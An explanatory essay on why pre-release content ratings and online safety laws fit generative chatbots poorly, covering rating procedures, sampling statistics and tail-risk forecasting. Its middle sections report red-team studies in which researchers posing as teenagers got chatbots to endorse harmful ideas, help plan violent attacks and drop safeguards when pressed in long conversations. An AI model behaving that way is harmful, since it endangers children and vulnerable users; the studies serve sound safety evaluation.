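# Why app-store ratings and pre-reviewed content rules fit generative systems poorly

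## How content ratings, online safety laws and generative systems work

A content rating is a label giving the youngest age for which someone has judged a film, game or app suitable. Online safety laws place duties on companies that run websites and apps, mainly concerning illegal material and material harmful to children. Both mostly took shape before generative systems were widely used. A generative system is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a user's prompt. Chatbots are the most familiar kind. Each thing a generative system produces, such as a single reply or picture, is an output.

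When a ten-year-old asks a homework chatbot what happened to soldiers in the trenches, the chatbot generates its answer on the spot, so no one can rate it beforehand. A cinema film about the First World War would have an age rating before she saw it. A video on a social network might not have a rating, but she or a parent could report it.

### Rating a finished work

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rates films for UK cinemas. Its guide for children, *How we rate films*, explains the process. The distributor sends in the finished film with a form giving its length, its release date and the rating the distributor wants, and pays by the minute, about £800 for a film of average length. Staff check the copy for glitches and missing parts, because the examiners have to rate exactly the film that audiences will see. Two examiners usually watch it together, note issues as they come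 up, discuss the rating and write a short explanation for parents. According to BBFC's *What is classification*, they consider violence, language, sex and drugs, as well as context, tone and the effect on an audience. Doubtful cases can go as high as the chief executive and the president.

This procedure requires a film, game or app whose content is settled before release and is the same for every reviewer and user. For example, if four minutes of a two-hour war film are horrible, the examiners will have seen those four minutes.

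Games are harder to rate because nobody can watch every way of playing one. For boxed games, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which covers North America, requires publishers to submit a questionnaire and a video of typical play that includes the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video, according to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*, and a publisher who leaves something out risks a fine of up to $1 million. In Europe, Pan European Game Information (PEGI) calculates a provisional rating from the publisher's questionnaire, and its administrators then review the game itself before the publisher may use the label.

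PEGI calls its traditional method "not at all practicable" for app stores that take in thousands of new products a day. Rating authorities from Europe, Australia, Brazil, North America and South Korea therefore formed the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which reversed the order of work.

Before publishing an app, a developer fills in a single IARC questionnaire about its content and what IARC calls interactive elements, such as purchases, contact with other users and the sharing of a user's location. Software applies each rating authority's criteria to the answers and immediately issues a rating for each region, free of charge. No rating authority has to look at the app first. The store shows each user the rating for their region. The authorities later check a cross-section of apps, chosen by keyword search, download numbers and requests from publishers and consumers, and correct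 wrong ratings in the stores. Developers have an incentive to answer truthfully, since Google warns that misrepresenting an app's content may lead to its removal or suspension. IARC counts more than 19 million games and apps with these self-declared ratings.

The homework chatbot can produce answers that fit different age ratings, even on the same day. Among the regional standards that Google lists for its store, PEGI 7 permits only very mild violence, implied or without realistic detail. PEGI 12 permits non-graphic violence towards human-looking characters, and PEGI 16 applies once violence looks as it would in real life. If these standards were applied to text, an answer about mud, rats and letters home would easily fit PEGI 7, while one that described in detail what shrapnel does to a face would presumably be rated 16 or above.

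PEGI has a label for apps that lack predefined content, such as streaming portals. Instead of an age, it shows a "parental guidance" icon, which warns that some of the app's content may not suit a child. The warning is accurate, but a parent can't use it to tell a carefully built homework chatbot from a carelessly built one.

Rating bodies have started to rate features as well as content. Since June 2026, PEGI's criteria for newly submitted games have covered spending, paid random items, rewards for returning every day and unrestricted communication (PEGI, 2026). Features are easier to rate in one respect, because a developer knows whether a game's chat is restricted without predicting what will appear in it.

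### What online safety law does instead

When someone posts a video on a social network, other people can see it at once. Online safety law mostly covers what the service does after that and how well the company has prepared for it.

The EU's Digital Services Act has the clearest example of a procedure called notice and action. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by a user at that user's request. Article 6 protects the service from liability for illegal material that users store there, as long as the service does not know about it and acts quickly once it does. Article 16 gives the service a way to find out by requiring it to let anyone report a specific item, with reasons and the item's exact location, such as a web address. The service then decides what to do and tells the person who complained. If it removes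 the item, Article 17 normally requires it to give reasons to the user who posted it.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also has take-down duties, but it places more weight on the service as a whole. It applies to search services and to services on which users share content with one another (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) requires the content-sharing services to run proportionate systems that minimise how long "priority" illegal content, such as terrorist material, stays online, and to take down illegal content swiftly when someone alerts them to it. The duties also cover the design of algorithms and features, staff policies, and the tools that let users control what they encounter. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal material, including depictions of serious violence.

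The regulator, Ofcom, sees its job as improving the systems that companies use, and does not require companies to remove particular posts, images or videos, according to its *Online safety rules* (2023). Ofcom has contrasted this with its older work on television and radio, where it judges content against set standards. So if a gruesome war video reaches a ten-year-old on a social network, Ofcom considers whether the company's moderation, reporting and recommendation systems were good enough. The EU Act also has duties of this kind, and the heaviest fall on the largest platforms and search engines.

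Neither Act generally requires a service to review content before publication. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act explicitly rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store or transmit. Under the accompanying recital, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recitals DSA 30*, nothing in the Act creates a general obligation to take proactive measures against illegal content.

The UK position is less clear-cut because section 10 of the Online Safety Act also requires services to use proportionate measures to "prevent individuals from encountering" priority illegal content, which is hard to do by acting only after people have seen it. Before the Bill became law, Open Rights Group's *Legal Advice on Prior Restraint Provisions in the Online Safety Bill* treated the matching clause as prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it reaches its audience. In SCL's *Ofcom’s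 Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), the lawyer Graham Smith argued that Ofcom's plans for automated detection were also prior restraint and took the UK further from the EU's ban on general monitoring.

Ofcom has since gone ahead with much of this. In May 2026 it recommended that certain sites and apps use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent (Ofcom, *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*, 2026). In November, its *Statement* (2026) recommended further detection technology for some providers.

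Smith is right that software which blocks an upload acts before publication, but this is very different from two people watching a film. Hash matching creates a digital fingerprint of a harmful image and checks new uploads for it. According to a government statement that Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, its purpose is to stop people re-uploading known images. It finds copies of material that somebody has already judged, and a newly written answer about the Somme is not a copy. Other detection tools can assess new material, but the Act imposes no general requirement that an examiner approve content before publication. The term "pre-reviewed" therefore suits films and boxed games much better than it suits what the two Acts regulate.

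The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires commercial online services to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, if the service is directed to children or the operator actually knows that a user is under 13. The law covers children's data, not the content they see. *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, by Federal Trade Commission staff, states that COPPA will not keep children away from pornography.

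### How a generative system makes an output

Google's app-store policy *AI-Generated Content* defines AI-generated content as content that generative models create from users' prompts. The prompt only partly determines the result.

The language model inside a chatbot works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Suppose the answer to the ten-year-old has reached "Many soldiers died of". The model might assign 0.5 to "disease", 0.3 to "wounds" and 0.1 to "gas", and spread the remainder over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The software would then draw "gas" one time in ten, and the probabilities for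 the rest of the answer would depend on that word.

If *c* stands for the text the model starts from and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of getting exactly that answer is a product:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = p(*x*₁ | *c*) × p(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × p(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

Small uncertainties therefore compound. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 200 steps, the chance of drawing it every time would be 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Most of the alternatives would give much the same answer in different words, but some would give a different answer.

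Randomness is only part of the difficulty. Developers can reduce it, even to the point where the software always picks the most likely token, but the answer would still depend on *c*, which differs for almost every user. This includes the child's question, with any spelling mistakes, and the earlier conversation, so a question about trenches may get a different answer after ten minutes on Wilfred Owen's poetry than after ten minutes on weapons. It usually includes instructions that the developer writes and the user does not see, such as to write for primary school pupils and leave out graphic detail. The probabilities also depend on the version of the model, which a developer can replace overnight without changing the app's name, icon or rating.

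Many image generators instead start from random noise and refine it in steps towards a picture that fits the prompt. Their output also depends on the prompt, the starting noise and the model version.

### Three assumptions

The older rules are hard to apply to the homework chatbot because they depend on three assumptions that people often conflate: that there is a fixed work to rate, that someone posted a stored item, and that the audience is known.

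Content ratings assume that a work is fixed. Film examination relies on this assumption completely. IARC relies on it less, because nobody has to see the app before it is rated, but the developer must know what is in the app to fill in the questionnaire, and an authority that checks it later must be able to see roughly what users see. The developer of the homework chatbot could truthfully answer that nobody put realistic violence into the app but that it might still show a child some. Updates had already weakened the assumption before chatbots. The ESRB, for instance, requires publishers to submit add-on content that exceeds a game's existing rating, though an add-on is itself a finished work that a rater can examine. The UK and EU Acts do not need a fixed work, because they cover social networks, where content changes constantly.

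Notice and action depends on there being a stored item to remove, and so do the UK's take-down duties. Suppose the chatbot gives the girl a gruesome answer and her father reports it. The company can delete the answer from her chat history, but no other child was going to read it there, and the next child to ask may get an answer just as bad. No user is owed reasons for the removal either, because no user posted the answer and the girl only asked the question. The father's report may still help the company find and fix a fault in the system.

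Duties about a service's systems depend much less on a stored item, because a chatbot's design shapes its answers. But Parliament applied the UK duties to search services and to services where users encounter one another's content, and a chatbot that talks to one child at a time may be neither. The poor fit comes from the laws' scope and has little to do with whether anyone reviewed the content in advance.

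All of these regimes rely to some extent on knowing who the audience is, but none of them fully ensures this. A rating specifies an age, but parents, cinemas and device settings have to match it to a child. In a survey that PEGI presented in its 2026 briefing, half of the 4,348 parents who recognised its icons said they used the ratings when buying games and always followed them; another quarter used them but did not always follow them. COPPA does not require a general-audience service to ask anyone's age. These gaps predate generative systems. For example, a twelve-year-old may watch an 18-rated film at a friend's house.

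Operators of generative systems could do more with a user's age than film distributors can. A film is the same for every viewer, but a developer who knows that a user is ten can instruct the chatbot to leave out violent details such as shrapnel. Without the age, the model has the same text to work from whether a ten-year-old or a sixth-former types a given question into a new conversation.

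## Why testing a sample of outputs is not the same as reviewing a work

A film examiner can state that a film contains no graphic violence because the examiner has watched all of it. Nobody can make that statement about the homework chatbot on the same grounds. The argument goes as follows:

1. A content rating is a judgement on everything in a work.
2. A generative system has no complete content to judge, because it makes each output on request.
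3. A reviewer can therefore look only at a sample of its outputs.
4. A sample can show roughly how often something happens, but it cannot show that it never happens.

The first premise is slightly too strong, because IARC issues ratings without an examiner. But the developer who answers its questionnaire knows whether the game has a torture scene, because someone on the team made it.

One technical objection to the second premise is that a chatbot's content is every answer it could give, but rating that whole set would not separate good chatbots from bad ones. The set does exist in a sense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, and each has a probability above zero unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens. These answers include a dry summary of trench warfare and also the most sickening passage that fits into 200 tokens, so an examiner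 who rated them all would have to give every chatbot an adult rating, however carefully its developer had built it. To tell a good chatbot from a bad one, the examiner has to ask how often each gives bad answers.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a reviewer holds *n* test conversations with the homework chatbot and finds no graphic violence in any of them. Let *p* be the failure rate, here the share of conversations that break the rule. If each test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

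(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes n randomly sampled tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If users hold 10 million conversations a day with the chatbot, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that it is.

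Ten million is not a large number for a popular chatbot. OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users for ChatGPT in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families.

Bringing the bound down to 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. At one minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time reviewer. Software can judge answers much faster, but it makes mistakes too. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, people would have about 3,000 false alarms to check. If one flagged conversation were a real failure, the developer would presumably change the system and have to start the count again.

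Looser standards take far fewer tests to check. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a chatbot must currently detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, such as a teenager describing a plan for suicide. By the same formula, 59 tests without a miss would be enough to support a claim that a chatbot meets that standard. Sampling works well when one miss in twenty is acceptable, but badly when one in a million is too many.

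The arithmetic also applies within a conversation. If the failure rate is 0.001 per turn, where a turn is one message and its reply, the chance of at least one failure in 200 turns is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot every evening could reach 200 turns in a week.

### Why failures cluster

These calculations assume independence, and real use breaks this assumption in several ways.

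The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent random draws from users' actual conversations. A reviewer who runs 150 variants of each of twenty questions gets 3,000 results but learns mainly about those twenty questions.

Turns in the same conversation also affect each other, since each reply becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next one. In an extreme case, an average failure rate of 0.001 per turn could mean that every reply is bad in one conversation out of 1,000 and no reply is bad in the others. Only 0.1% of conversations would then contain a failure, instead of the 18% expected if turns failed independently, but the child in that one conversation would get 200 bad replies in a row.

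That child is unlikely to be a random one, because conversations often go wrong over what the user writes about. A girl who is preoccupied with losing weight will probably raise it again tomorrow, so her failure rate could be far above the average, while most of her classmates never see a failure. An average over all users is therefore a poor guide to the risk for the children a rating is most supposed to protect.

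### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

A developer may be able to predict a failure that is too rare to turn up in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, started from the observation that a prompt can be dangerous even if its first answer is harmless. If someone sent the same prompt 10,000 times and got 20 harmful answers, the prompt would have what they call an elicitation probability of about 0.002. When users send *n* prompts with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and get one answer to each, the chance of at least one failure is:

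1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from a few very risky prompts. Jones and colleagues found that the riskiest prompt gets riskier as the number of prompts grows. If *p* is the probability that this prompt produces the harmful output, −ln *p* shrinks by roughly the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 test prompts fails 1 time in 1,000, and the worst of 1,000 fails 1 time in 100. If *p* is the worst prompt's failure rate, −ln *p* has dropped by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it drops by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches about 2.0 at 100,000 prompts, so the forecast is that the worst of them would fail about 13% of the time. In practice, the researchers fit a line through the ten riskiest test prompts.

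They tried this mainly on versions of Anthropic's Claude, with prompts designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. A factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin, but such a forecast is more informative than the rule of three, which gives only an upper limit.

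The method has limits that matter for ratings. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and going from 3,000 tests to a single day of 10 million conversations exceeds that, although they expect the method to extend further. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful text because it is quick to compute, but a chatbot could express the same harmful advice in thousands of ways. They also assumed that real prompts resemble the test prompts.

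Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, removed the need for one fixed text. They first put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, without any tricks to get around the safety training. When they took one answer per question, always choosing the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they drew 10,000 answers per question at random, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. A reviewer who asks each question once will therefore miss most of the questions that can produce a harmful answer. The 74% is not a failure rate, since for many questions nearly all the answers were fine.

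Drawing 10,000 answers per question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model produces a certain harmful answer with probability 0.1 and the original with probability 0.0001, each appearance of that answer counts as only 0.001 of a failure. The method gave estimates as good as those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas testers using the rule of three would need 30,000 tests without a failure to rule out a higher probability.

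Others are building on both papers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train models so that small tests give more accurate forecasts of their worst failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) is about using the results of a first, shallow test to choose which prompts to run again.

These methods make sampling more efficient, but they are mostly useful to developers. Altering a model as Angell and colleagues did requires its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their main models. An app-store reviewer with a phone can only type questions and read the answers. Even an accurate estimate of 1 in 10,000 measures only how often a kind of output occurs.

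### Test prompts and children's prompts

A test measures the failure rate only for the prompts it includes, and small differences in wording can change that rate enormously. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer about twice in 10,000 tries when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They then had another model produce 25 harmless-looking rewordings. For the worst one, about how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread", the estimate rose to 45%.

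Children do not write like the people who design tests, and this difference can skew the results. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) collected realistic questions for ages 7 to 11 and compared prompts that gave no sign of a child, hinted at one, or stated the child's age. Scores for child-appropriate answers were 8.6% to 46.8% higher with hints than without, and stating the age added another 9.9% to 30.4%. A reviewer who types like an adult will therefore underestimate how well a chatbot answers children who sound like children. If the reviewer writes "I am nine", the test will overstate how well the chatbot answers the many children who never mention their age.

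But sounding young does not always help. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, ran 1,200 conversations between chatbots and software that imitated children at four stages of development. Leading models scored up to 11.5% worse with the youngest simulated children than in standard tests. The researchers argue that developers have in effect tuned safety for a typical adult. The two studies do not really contradict each other, because they measured different things with different simulated children. But a reviewer could not have guessed either result from tests with adult prompts.

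The best test prompts would be real ones from children's private chats. The company has these chats, but giving them to outside reviewers would create a privacy problem. Researchers have mostly pretended to be children instead.

### What happened when researchers posed as teenagers

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Clark posed as three troubled teenagers to ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Replika and several bots that offer therapy. Each teenager asked the chatbots to support two bad ideas, and Clark pressed for a clear position. None supported a boy with mania trying cocaine. Nine supported a depressed girl spending a month in her bedroom without talking to another person, and three supported a 14-year-old going on a date with a 24-year-old teacher.

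Clark gives the total as 19 endorsements out of 60, or 32%, though the breakdowns by chatbot and by idea both add up to 20. The study's size and design are a larger problem. One person chose the chatbots for convenience, played all the teenagers, and decided which ideas were harmful. That person presented each idea to each chatbot only once, so the results can't show how often the same chatbot would have answered differently.

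*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) used a better design. One investigator presented three cases from medical teaching, about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, to 25 of the most visited chatbots. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged the replies appropriate in 25 of 30 conversations with general assistants (83.3%) but in only 10 of 45 with companion chatbots (22.2%). General assistants referred the teenager to specific resources in 73.3% of conversations, and companion chatbots did so in 11.1%.

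The gap between the two groups is too large to attribute to chance, but the individual figures are much less certain. Even if the 30 conversations with general assistants were independent, the 95% interval around 83.3% would run from about 65% to 94%. They were not fully independent, because they came from ten chatbots with three conversations each, which also provides very little evidence about any one chatbot.

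The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested fewer chatbots more intensively with CNN for its report *Killer Apps*. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers created accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025 on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports more than 700 responses.

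Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, ASIS International reports. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. An identical age label for all ten would hide these large differences, which parents would want to know about. However, in slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), the Center lists kinds of help ranging from maps of schools to advice on which weapons are best for mass harm. A map is usually harmless by itself, so the accuracy of the percentages depends a lot on whether the scorers were right to judge each answer by the conversation around it.

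All three teams deliberately chose difficult situations, which is sensible because a random sample of homework questions would contain very few crises. As a result, the 32% figure is not an estimate of the share of teenagers' conversations that go wrong. The same applies to the failure rate in *CAREBench* (2026), which is the share of unacceptable responses to prompts that each contain a hidden risk to a child. Every leading model in that evaluation had serious gaps.

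Estimating a failure rate for ordinary use from such a result requires knowing how often the difficult situation arises. If 1 conversation in 1,000 included a crisis and 20% of those got a bad reply, the overall failure rate would be 1 in 5,000, or 2,000 failures a day among 10 million daily conversations (again with invented figures). The company may know how often crises come up, but outsiders usually don't.

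### Safeguards in long conversations

Most tests are short. Clark's conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and even then several chatbots that first raised concerns about an idea endorsed it when Clark pressed them. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT "becomes less safe during extended conversations". After testing several leading chatbots on teenagers' mental health, it asked AI companies to fix safeguards that weaken in long conversations. In Arif and colleagues' simulated conversations, quality fell by up to 0.959 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

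One likely reason is that the developer's hidden instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows. After 200 turns of a gruesome war story, the story makes up nearly all the text the model uses to generate its next reply.

If the failure rate rises during a conversation, a reviewer who stops early can underestimate the risk. Suppose the rate is 0.0001 per turn for the first 100 turns and 0.002 per turn for the next 100. About 1% of conversations would contain a failure by turn 100, and about 19% would by turn 200.

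Reviewers could test longer conversations, but a 200-turn test requires 200 times as many replies as a single question. They also can't write the whole test in advance, because what a child types next depends on the last reply. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, and suggest that testing longer conversations would need software to simulate the user. The results would then depend on how well that software imitates a real user, such as a lonely fourteen-year-old.

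### Changes after approval

A test of a chatbot covers only the version the reviewer tested, and the company can change what runs on its servers at any time.

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 gave Common Sense Media an unusually good opportunity to measure such a change. It had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, and it ran the same prompts again from 25 August to 28 September. The two rounds totalled more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT for Teens consists of settings, hidden instructions, interface features and classifiers (software that sorts text into categories), rather than a separate app or model. OpenAI switches these on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to teenagers.

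Before the tests, three psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. After the launch, the share of replies to those prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that named a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. Encouragement to involve a trusted adult, however, rose from 87% to 94%. The share of replies with a hotline rose from 4% to 58% on substance use but fell from 63% to 3% on depression. An approval of the July version for teenagers based on its answers about depression would have been out of date by September.

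The study has weaknesses. It used only 201 prompts, so some of the smaller changes could be chance, such as the fall from 77% to 74% in replies that gave any resource. Common Sense Media did not measure how closely its scorers agreed, and all the testing took place in the San Francisco Bay Area. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI disputes the findings and argues that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. OpenAI also told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before parents can receive alerts, and some of the accounts in the separate test of those alerts were newer than that.

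Common Sense Media also concedes that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen settings may not explain the differences. This is a serious problem for judging whether the teen settings work, but it hardly matters for the argument about ratings, because the answers changed either way and an outsider could not tell why.

A change of model provides weaker evidence. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as three 13-year-olds in 2025, with 20 prepared prompts for each. The Center asked the same questions again after OpenAI released GPT-5, and the share of harmful responses rose from 43% to 53%, according to a summary of its talk by Better Internet for Kids. But PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reported that the Center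 had classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous in the original study. If both that figure and the 43% describe the older model, they differ by about as much as the supposed rise.

Updates can also make chatbots safer. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that newer chatbots respond much better than earlier ones to simulated teenagers who explicitly say they want to die. Making each update wait for approval would discourage such improvements. The alternative is to keep testing after release. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, a commentary on companion chatbots, argues that developers should have to show safe behaviour across repeated testing and major updates.

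### Do games, broadcasts, browsers and human error undermine the argument?

Games vary from player to player, yet rating bodies have handled them for decades. The ESRB can ask for a video of a game's most extreme content only because the publisher knows what that is. However many ways the parts of the game can combine, someone wrote the dialogue and animated the injuries. The developer of the homework chatbot could not submit its most extreme answer, because nobody has ever seen it. The same problem applies to a game whose characters improvise with a language model.

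A live football match cannot be rated for bad language in advance because its content does not exist yet. Society still controls live broadcasts without rating them first. A broadcaster employs people who know the rules, may use a short delay, and answers to a regulator afterwards. This counts against the claim that content must be fixed before anybody can regulate it, but it does not show that ratings can work without fixed content. The comparison with generative systems is also limited. Everyone watching a channel sees the same match, so the regulator can judge it from one recording. A regulator would need ten million recordings to judge ten million conversations this way, and most of those conversations are private.

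The comparison with web browsers is harder to answer, because app stores have carried browsers for years even though a browser can display almost anything and its developer has never seen most of it. Chatbots are therefore not the first apps without fixed content. But a browser's age label mainly means that the app gives access to the web, not that anyone has assessed what a child will see there. A label like that on a chatbot would be no more help in choosing between two products than PEGI's "parental guidance" icon. It would also ignore the fact that a chatbot's developer, unlike a browser's, has a great deal of control over the answers.

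Human examiners miss things and disagree, but when one overlooks a scene, a colleague can correct the mistake by watching the same film. A reviewer of a generative system can correctly judge 3,000 sampled answers to be harmless, and a ten-year-old may still get an answer about shrapnel that was not in the sample. Rereading the 3,000 answers would not reveal it.

Human error makes it unreasonable to require proof that a chatbot never fails a child, since no teacher or film examiner could meet that standard. Common Sense Media concedes this when it explains its 95% threshold, and its risk ratings combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood. A severe harm is rated "high" risk even if it is unlikely, and a negligible one is never rated above "low".

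Testing a sample of outputs is a workable way to rate a chatbot, but the label means something different from a film's. Unlike a film's age rating, the assessment also depends partly on how many people use the product, because a failure rate that is tolerable in a niche app can harm many children in a popular one.

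## How Apple and Google rate apps that generate content

Apple uses its own rating system for the App Store rather than IARC's. A developer fills in a questionnaire on App Store Connect, Apple's website for managing apps, and Apple calculates a rating from the answers. Every app must have a rating to appear in the store, and the parental controls on Apple's devices rely on it.

Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* divides the questions into three groups. The first covers controls inside the app, such as tools for parents or an age check. The second covers capabilities, such as opening any web page, messaging other users, following a social feed or sharing a location, and the developer answers only whether each is present. The third and longest group covers content. For most content descriptors, such as profanity or realistic violence, the developer chooses between none, infrequent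 and frequent. A few, such as gambling and loot boxes (paid random items), are marked only as present or absent.

Each answer has a minimum age, and the highest of these ages becomes the app's rating: 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ or 18+. For instance, a game with frequent cartoon violence gets 13+, but adding betting with real money raises its rating to 18+.

### Rating the homework chatbot

None of Apple's listed capabilities describes the homework chatbot. Apple defines "messaging and chat" as users communicating with one another. "User-generated content" means the broad distribution of content that users create, but the chatbot shows each answer to one child. If the chatbot can't open web pages, its developer can truthfully say that it has none of the listed capabilities.

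Apple tells parents on its *Age Ratings* page that developers must disclose sensitive content and any features that might introduce it, such as web access or advertising. A language model is clearly such a feature, so it is odd that Apple doesn't ask developers a separate question about it.

The rating therefore depends on the content descriptors. The ages below are Apple's, and the pupils' questions are invented.

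| Descriptor | A question that might lead to it | Infrequent | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature or suggestive themes (these include war) | Why did Britain enter the war? | 9+ | 16+ |
| Guns or other weapons | How did a machine gun work? | 9+ | 13+ |
| Medical or treatment information | How do you treat trench foot? | 13+ | 16+ |
| Sexual content or nudity | What do Romeo and Juliet do after the wedding? | 13+ | 18+ |
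| Realistic violence | What happened to the men who went over the top? | 13+ | 18+ |
| Prolonged graphic or sadistic realistic violence | What does shrapnel do to a face? | Not allowed in the store | Not allowed in the store |
| Graphic sexual content and nudity | A request for pornography | Not allowed in the store | Not allowed in the store |

A developer who answers "infrequent" to the first five and "none" to the last two gets 13+. That rating makes the ten-year-old too young for a chatbot built for primary schools. A chatbot that never mentioned the war would still get 9+ if it gave advice on healthy eating, because health and wellness topics have a minimum rating of 9+ however rarely they come up.

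Apple gives no threshold for "frequent" and does not explain what total the developer should measure it against. Suppose 2,000 children each ask the chatbot five questions in a day, and 100 of them, who are studying the First World War, ask three questions each about it. War comes up in 300 of 10,000 answers, or 3%, which sounds infrequent, but it comes up in 60% of the answers those 100 children receive. The developer could defend either "infrequent", which gives a 9+ rating for this descriptor, or "frequent", which gives 16+.

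Frequency is a matter of judgement in games too, but a developer decides how often a game shows violence, and anyone checking the rating can play the same levels. How often the chatbot describes violence depends on what users ask, so the frequency will change when the class moves on to the Tudors, and it may rise.

The choice also affects ratings differently in each country. If the developer answers "frequent" for mature themes and "infrequent" for realistic violence, the chatbot gets 16+ under Apple's general scale, A18 in Brazil and 12+ in South Korea, where frequent and infrequent mature themes have the same minimum age. Part of this variation comes from how much weight each scale gives to a frequency that the developer had to guess, whereas film ratings vary because countries disagree about what suits children.

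Developers will probably guess low, because answering "none" throughout earns a 4+ rating and the largest possible audience, while a more careful competitor gets 13+. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require honest answers and warn that a wrong rating could prompt an inquiry from regulators. But it would be hard to show that "none" was dishonest if the developer had instructed the model to avoid violence and had seen none in its own tests.

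Developers also have to interpret "none" loosely in the last two rows of the table. Apple does not publish apps that contain even infrequent graphic sexual content or prolonged graphic violence, though other app marketplaces and websites may distribute them. Apple evidently doesn't apply this rule literally, because that would exclude any chatbot whose model can write a pornographic scene, however rarely it does so, and ChatGPT is in the App Store. Developers presumably answer "none" because they forbid such output and their output filters (software that checks prompts and outputs and blocks some of them) catch most of it. Unlike "none" for a film, which means that nobody included such a scene, "none" for a chatbot means that the developer considers the failure rate low enough to ignore, and Apple doesn't ask developers to report that rate.

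### From BlueMail to a rule for companions

Apple's first well-known dispute over a generative app involved BlueMail, an email app rated 4+. In early 2023, its developer, Blix, submitted an update that used ChatGPT's technology to draft messages from the user's earlier emails and calendar. Apple's reviewers worried that the tool could produce content unsuitable for children, and asked Blix either to raise the rating to 17+, then the highest, or to add content filtering. MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* relays this account from a Wall Street Journal report.

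Blix replied that the app already filtered content, that a 17+ rating could put off new users, and that other apps advertising similar features had no such restriction. Apple said developers could appeal and that it was looking into the complaint. Microsoft's Bing app, which had just added a ChatGPT-based chatbot, was rated 17+ in Apple's store but had no such rating on Google Play.

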